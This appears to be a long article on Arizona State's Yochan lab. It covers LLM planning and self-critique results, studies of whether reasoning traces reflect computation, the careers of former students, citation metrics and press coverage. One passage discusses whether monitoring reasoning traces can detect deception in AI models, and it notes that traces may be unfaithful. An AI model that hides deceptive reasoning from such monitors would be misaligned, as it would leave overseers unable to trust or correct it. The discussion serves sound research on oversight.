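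Obfuscation cost Gemini 3.1 Pro only 14 problems. It may have seen similar problems in training, and its reasoning traces often identified the original domain from its structure alone. That happened in four of the eight domains and never in the other four. But the net loss was seven problems in each group, so recognising the domain doesn't seem to explain the high score. (The Yochan researchers might object to reading the traces this way at all, for reasons that come up below.)

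The claim about self-checking has weakened too. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, at Google DeepMind, had Gemini 1.5 Pro criticise and revise its own plans without an outside verifier. They compared the results with Stechly's on the same kinds of problem:

| Study and problem | No checking | Self-checking | Perfect verifier |
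|---|---|---|---|
| Stechly, Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Google, Blocksworld | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Stechly, Mystery | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Google, Mystery | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |

The flat statement in the 2024 position paper that language models "cannot improve by self-critiquing" was too strong even then, because self-checking had already improved Stechly's own Blocksworld result.

Of the many differences between the two studies, the instructions for checking mattered most. Google told the model to check a plan as a verifier does, by taking each action in turn, looking up its preconditions, deciding whether they held, and writing out the resulting state. The studies also differed in their setup. Stechly used GPT-4 and problems in English, while Google used PDDL, included earlier failed plans and up to 16 solved problems in the prompt, and took a majority vote over five checks.

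Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt, testing it on problems with up to seven blocks. With the detailed instructions but no solved examples of checking, accuracy rose from about 56% to 79.5%. It fell to 74.4% when they removed the domain model, and to 64% when they also removed the numbered steps. With only a general request to verify the plan, accuracy was 57.5%, barely higher than without checking. The models dated from October 2024, so newer reasoning models can't account for the gain.

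Language models can therefore now plan, even when the names are meaningless, and can improve their plans by checking them. But their plans still aren't guaranteed to work. Gemini 1.5 Pro's most common checking error was to approve a bad plan, and Corrêa and colleagues needed a verifier to find out which plans worked. Classical planners also need far less hardware. Those in the comparison ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. The comparison accepted any valid plan, but Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible.

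### How the group explains reasoning models

*Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) gives the group's explanation of why reasoning models do better. During training, the model produces many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. Training then makes the attempts that end in correct answers more likely. The group sees this as using LLM-Modulo during training instead of when the model is in use, with the verifier's judgements trained into the model.

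This is a sensible account of where the ability comes from, but it doesn't justify the claim that language models can't plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no verifier to consult while solving Corrêa's problems. In 2024 the group could reply that o1 was a different kind of system, and the o1 papers called it "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier language models. That reply is harder to defend because the later paper describes reasoning models as language models with additional training.

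The 2024 position paper also argued that a language model can't be reasoning in any principled way, because it spends the same computing time on each token (a word or piece of a word), however hard the question. Reasoning models weaken this argument because they can write more tokens before answering. The group responds by questioning what those extra tokens do.

### Do reasoning traces mean what they seem to?

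The traces of large models are long, ambiguous and hard to check. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided the problem by training small models from scratch on mazes. Each 30-by-30 maze came with a shortest path and a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* repeatedly expands the square with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g is the cost of reaching square n and h is an estimate of the distance left. The trace records every square as the search adds it to its list of candidates and later closes it. A program can replay the trace and find any step that A\* would not allow.

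One model learned from correct traces. Another learned from swapped traces, so that each maze came with its own correct path but a search record from a different maze. A third saw only mazes and answers. Each had 500,000 training examples. These are the results for models trained on mazes without loops:

| Training data | Same kind of maze | Unfamiliar cave-like maze |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
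| Correct traces | 79.9% | 0% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |

A second set of models was trained on mazes with randomly placed walls. On mazes of that kind, the models trained on swapped traces scored 89.1%, against 56.2% for those trained on correct traces. The swapped-trace models never produced a trace that was valid for the maze they were given. Mixing correct and swapped traces lowered accuracy, which suggests that a consistent pattern mattered more than a meaningful one.

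Further training with rewards for correct answers raised the accuracy of the second set's correct-trace model from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The traces of the first set's model, however, stayed about 98% valid on familiar mazes.

Trace length was also a poor guide to difficulty. On familiar mazes, harder problems got longer traces. But when Valmeekam and colleagues removed all the walls, the model solved only 5 of 100 trivial problems and often kept writing until it reached its length limit. They suggest that trace length reflects how unfamiliar a problem is. Corrêa's results are consistent with this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer traces for obfuscated problems, which are no harder for a search algorithm.

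The experiment shows that a trace can improve answers without describing how the model reached them. It doesn't show that a model trained on meaningful traces ignores their content. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of the correct answers from the first model trained on correct traces followed a valid trace. The validity test is also very strict, because one illegal step in thousands of tokens makes the whole trace invalid.

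A more direct test is to change a trace and see whether the answer changes. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports this test on multiplication and similar tasks. When the researchers altered an intermediate number, the later steps and the answer changed to match. Removing the words around the numbers made little difference. In those tasks, at least, the model was using the intermediate numbers it had written.

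*State over Tokens* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. A language model starts each step of its computation with only the text so far, so the trace has to carry any information the model needs for later steps. The tokens can do this even if their ordinary English meaning is misleading. This view is consistent with the claim by Valmeekam and colleagues, who say only that traces need not have a meaning people can read.

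Mazes are very different from the text that commercial models produce, so the group has also studied larger models. Valmeekam and colleagues found broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a pretrained model. In a 2026 paper on question answering, Siddhant Bhambri, Upasana Biswas and Kambhampati found that models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers could outperform those trained on correct traces. DeepSeek-R1's long traces were the most useful for training, but participants rated them the hardest to interpret.

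In another 2026 study, Vardhan Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati showed people answers they couldn't check for themselves, with or without a reasoning trace or a summary of one. Both made people more likely to trust the answer, even when it was wrong. This is a practical reason not to present a trace as an explanation, whatever the tokens turn out to do inside the model.

The group extends this doubt to AI safety, where some researchers want to monitor traces for signs of deception or other bad behaviour. Kambhampati and colleagues call it unwise to depend on such monitoring in safety-critical settings and recommend checking the answers independently. But monitoring can help even if traces aren't always faithful explanations, because some may still reveal a forbidden step. Independent checks also need a standard of correctness, which exists for a Blocksworld plan but often not for an essay or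 advice.

The paper makes an exception for tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software while it works. These have to mean something outside the model, and some of their effects can't be undone. A 2026 paper by Vineeth Balasubramanian, Kambhampati and others therefore extends LLM-Modulo to check a model's steps as it takes them, as well as its final answer.

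## Where did the researchers go, and what do citations show?

Kambhampati's November 2024 CV lists 31 doctoral dissertations, the first from 1996 and eleven from 2020 or later. Valmeekam defended his a year after the CV, bringing the total to at least 32. Six of the 31 dealt with databases, web search or social media rather than planning.

The CV is less reliable on where people work now, because many of the posts it lists as current are years old. It lists Bryce as an assistant professor at Utah State University, a job he left in 2013 according to a staff directory, The Org's *Daniel Bryce*. It also lists William Cushing, who finished in 2012, as still a postdoc with Stuart Russell at Berkeley. So the last column of the table gives the most recent post supported by a source other than the CV, with that source's year.

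| Person | Degree at ASU | Subject | First known post | Latest confirmed post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biplav Srivastava | PhD, 2000 | Planning with resources | IBM, by 2011 | None (CV: University of South Carolina) |
| Minh Do | PhD, 2004 | Planning with time and resources | PARC | NASA, 2022 |
| Daniel Bryce | PhD, 2007 | Planning under uncertainty | Utah State University | SIFT, undated |
| J. Benton | PhD, 2012 | Partial satisfaction planning | SIFT | NASA, 2026 |
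| Kartik Talamadupula | PhD, 2014 | Human-robot teams | IBM | IBM, 2016 |
| Tathagata Chakraborti | PhD, 2018 | Human-aware planning | IBM | IBM, 2021 |
| Anagha Kulkarni | PhD, 2021 | Human-aware AI | Invitae (CV only) | None |
| Sarath Sreedharan | PhD, 2022 | Explainable human-AI interaction | Colorado State University | Colorado State University, 2024 |
| Lin Guan | PhD, 2024 | Learning from human feedback | Meta | Meta, 2025 or later |
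| Mudit Verma | PhD, 2024 | Learning from human feedback | Google (CV only) | None |
| Karthik Valmeekam | PhD, 2025 | Language models and planning | Amazon | Amazon, 2025 |
| Kaya Stechly | MA in linguistics | Language models and reasoning, in the lab | Yale, as a doctoral student | Yale, 2025 |

PARC is the research centre that Xerox founded in Palo Alto, and SIFT (Smart Information Flow Technologies) is a research company.

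### Planning labs, IBM and the AI companies

The planning students of the 2000s mostly stayed in planning. ICAPS's 2022 programme committee included Do, of NASA, and its *Program Commitee* for 2026 lists Benton at NASA too. Bryce moved from Utah State to SIFT. There he has led projects on planning laboratory experiments, according to UC Santa Cruz OSPO's *Dan Bryce*, and he chairs the group developing a standard format for laboratory protocols. This work suits a planning researcher, since a protocol is a sequence of actions that a person or a robot must be able to carry out in order. Bryce and Benton also kept writing together. ML Anthology's *Bryce, Daniel* lists joint papers from 2015 and 2016, the second about keeping domain models up to date.

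Srivastava is still publishing at ICAPS, the field's main conference, 26 years after his doctorate. It accepted a 2026 paper he wrote with three colleagues on using probabilistic planning to rate the robustness of AI systems that combine several models. In between, he spent time at IBM, where he was a Master Inventor for three terms, according to his own page.

In the 2010s, IBM came closest to being a regular employer of the group's researchers. Talamadupula went there after his doctorate. When Chakraborti won an IBM fellowship in 2016, with a $20,000 stipend and $10,000 for his education, IBM assigned him Talamadupula as a mentor, according to ASU News' *Improving robot-human collaboration with the help of IBM*. Chakraborti said at the time that he "wouldn't be surprised if I end up there". He did, and ICAPS's 2021 *Senior Program Committee* page lists him at IBM Research AI. He was still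 publishing in 2025, including a paper on how well language models process the output of software tools, though the entry on his dblp bibliography page, *Tathagata Chakraborti*, gives no employer.

These careers overlapped closely. Patent Leaderboard's *Tathagata Chakraborti* lists Chakraborti, Talamadupula and Srivastava, whose doctorates span 18 years, as inventors on an October 2023 patent on training reinforcement learning agents. The patent's date isn't evidence that any of them was at IBM in 2023, since patents often take years to issue.

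The three most recent doctoral graduates in the table went to companies that build large language models. Guan joined Meta in July 2024 and now works on reinforcement learning for its AI assistant and agents. He is in Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division Meta set up in mid-2025. Valmeekam interned at Amazon in the summer of 2024, working on language models and planning. He returned in June 2025, five months before his defence, to join the team that develops Amazon's Nova models. Verma is in Google's Gemini group, according to the CV.

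Guan, at least, continued to work on the same subject. Guan and colleagues later trained language-model agents in a few environments and tested them in unfamiliar ones. Agents transferred better when the training environments contained more information and required more complex planning.

Three people are too few to establish a pattern, and other recent graduates went to J.P. Morgan, Manulife and a postdoc at the University of Maryland, according to the CV. The group had also sent people to big technology companies before. Zaiqing Nie went to Microsoft and Sushovan De to Google, but they had worked on databases and data cleaning. After 2022, these companies also had an obvious use for people who had studied planning and human feedback.

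The CV lists five of the 31 doctoral graduates in faculty posts, not counting Bryce's former post. Sreedharan's job most clearly continues the lab's work. He runs the Human-Aware Planning and Interaction Lab at Colorado State, and its projects include tutoring systems for bee conservation, according to The Hindu's *Payyoli native named one of ‘AI’s 10 to Watch’*.

A list of doctoral graduates also leaves out some important contributors. Stechly, first author on the papers about chain-of-thought prompting and self-checking, took a master's degree in linguistics under Kathryn Pruitt while working in the lab. She began a computer science doctorate at Yale in June 2025. XuanLong Nguyen, who worked with Kambhampati to derive distance estimates from planning graphs, was also a master's student and finished in 2001.

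### Dissertation awards

ICAPS gives an annual award for the best dissertation in planning. Bryce won it in 2009, and Menkes van den Briel received an honourable mention the same year. Chakraborti was a runner-up in 2019, Kulkarni in 2022 and Sreedharan in 2023. Three of these five dissertations were on human-aware AI. The planning specialists who selected them would have read the work closely, so their choices are decent evidence that the field took the group's second period as seriously as its first.

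Sreedharan says in *Human-Aware AI* that the dissertation also won one of the ASU engineering school's Dean's Dissertation Awards in 2022. Zahra Zahedi, who studied people's trust in machines, won the same award in 2024. The magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, which periodically names ten promising young researchers "AI's 10 to Watch", chose Chakraborti in 2020 and Sreedharan later.

The language-model work has had less time to receive honours of this kind. IBM gave Valmeekam a doctoral fellowship in 2024 for his research on whether language models can reason and plan, and machine-learning conferences gave several of the papers "spotlight" status, which a small share of accepted papers receive.

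### What do the citation totals mean?

On his home page, Kambhampati jokes about "mounting evidence" that other people read some of his group's papers. By November 2024, Google Scholar showed 18,696 citations and an h-index of 68.

The h-index is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. A researcher whose five papers have 50, 10, 4, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 3, because four papers have at least three citations but only three have at least four. If the top paper went from 50 citations to 5,000, the index would still be 3. A high h-index therefore requires many well-cited papers, and a single hit has little effect on it.

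Kambhampati's h-index of 68 means that his 68 most-cited papers have at least 68 × 68 = 4,624 citations between them. That is a quarter of his total, and the index doesn't show how the rest are distributed. His CV also lists an i10-index of 279, which means that 279 of his papers have at least ten citations each.

These numbers vary widely between databases. Scinapse lists 4,338 citations and an h-index of 32 for Kambhampati, on an undated page. That total covers all 290 of his publications, yet his Google Scholar h-index of 68 implies at least 4,624 citations for his top 68 alone. Google Scholar covers many preprints, workshop papers and theses that other databases miss, so a fair comparison between two researchers needs counts from the same database on the same day. Scinapse also lists him as lead author of 246 of the 290 publications. Students come first on most of the group's papers,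 so it probably counts the senior author, who is listed last, as a lead.

Both totals cover Kambhampati's whole career, going back to a 1986 article on path planning for mobile robots that he wrote as a student at Maryland, so they don't show how many citations went to work from each of the lab's three periods. The Google Scholar figure also stops two months after the first papers on o1, so it misses most of the response to the group's work on reasoning models.

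Comparing papers by total citations would favour the older ones. By late 2024, the main journal article on planning-graph heuristics had been collecting citations for 22 years, and PlanBench for about two. Dividing each paper's citations by its age helps correct for this. For example, hypothetical totals of 440 for the first and 40 for the second would both average 20 a year.

But an annual citation rate is also biased, because it partly measures how many people are writing about a subject. ICAPS received 397 submissions in 2026 and published 90 of them, according to ICAPS's *Preface* (2026). If all 90 had cited the planning-graph article, it would have gained 90 citations. The largest machine-learning conferences get tens of thousands of submissions, so a benchmark for language models can pass 90 citations while most of the field ignores it. A higher rate for PlanBench would show that it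 reached a bigger audience, but not that it changed its own field more.

### What the counts hide

A citation adds one to the total whatever the reason for it. Three recent works described in earlier sections show the range of reasons. Besch and colleagues build on model reconciliation but reject one of its assumptions. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* treats model reconciliation as background. In their updated comparison, Corrêa and colleagues take up the group's question about language models and reach a very different answer. A benchmark can gain citations from being disputed, since people who think its conclusion is wrong have to cite it.

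Each citation of a paper also counts once for every co-author. PlanBench has five authors: Valmeekam, Matthew Marquez, Alberto Olmo, Sreedharan and Kambhampati. Adding up their profiles to measure the lab would therefore count each PlanBench citation five times. The order of names isn't a reliable guide to who did the work either. *Beyond Semantics*, the study of maze-solving models and their reasoning traces, has five authors, and Valmeekam's page lists four of them as equal contributors.

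Kambhampati's own citation total is a poor substitute for the lab's in other ways. It includes his papers from before he came to ASU and the group's work on databases, social media and network security. It leaves out what former students publish without him, such as Sreedharan's research at Colorado State. Yochan deserves some of the credit for any influence that research has, but no citation database records this.

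Readers may also credit Yochan with work from other groups. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), by Chengshuai Zhao, Zhen Tan and colleagues at ASU, argues that written-out reasoning breaks down on problems unlike the training data. None of the authors belongs to Yochan, but readers could easily mistake the paper for the lab's because it comes from Arizona State and makes a very similar argument. The senior author, Huan Liu, runs a separate data-mining lab, though he sat on Valmeekam's dissertation committee, and Yochan's list of papers includes a 2024 workshop paper he wrote with Siddhant Bhambri, Amrita Bhattacharjee and Kambhampati. The two groups have overlapping interests, but papers from one shouldn't count towards the other.

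### Tutorials and the press

Citation counts barely reflect the influence of conference tutorials, which are teaching sessions, often four hours long, for researchers who want to learn a subject. Kambhampati has given them since 1999, and their topics follow the lab's history. The first surveyed planning in general. In 2007 he taught planning-graph heuristics with Bryce, and with Do and Terry Zimmerman he taught how to plan when there are too many goals and too few resources. By 2020 the subject was explainable and deceptive behaviour. Valmeekam and Guan were among his co-presenters for sessions on language models and planning at ICAPS in 2023 and at AAAI, a large general AI conference, in 2024.

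Someone who learns an idea from a tutorial or from one of Kambhampati's YouTube lectures may use it for years and cite a textbook or nothing at all. His teaching did earn him the 2025 Outstanding Educator Award from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs the AAAI conference. He was the association's president from 2016 to 2018 and argued for human-aware AI in his presidential address.

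Human-aware planning is now an established part of the planning field. It was one of four special tracks at ICAPS in 2026, where planning with language models had a workshop. Kambhampati co-chaired the track in 2022, so he directly helped establish the subject, although other groups were working on it too.

Press coverage has reached far more people, but much of it has little to do with the lab's research. Of the 23 items that the CV lists for 2024, ten come from *Analytics India Magazine*. At least five concern faked images, videos or voices, including two about convincing fake pictures of Katy Perry at that year's Met Gala, which she did not attend. Journalists were calling Kambhampati as an articulate AI professor who was easy to reach. The resulting coverage is useful to the public, but people learn little about planning from it.

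Some of the coverage concerns specific results. *The Next Web* wrote about the first language-model benchmark in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, under a headline saying that large language models can't plan "even if they write fancy essays". In May 2024 the *New York Times* covered the group's research in an article about AI hype. According to the lab's paper list, a *Nature* editorial and a *Nature* news feature mentioned the group's first o1 paper. A two-hour interview on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* in August 2024 had more than 67,000 views by that November. The interview and the early articles came before the models that overturned the group's unqualified claim about planning, so many readers and viewers will have heard the claim without the later results.
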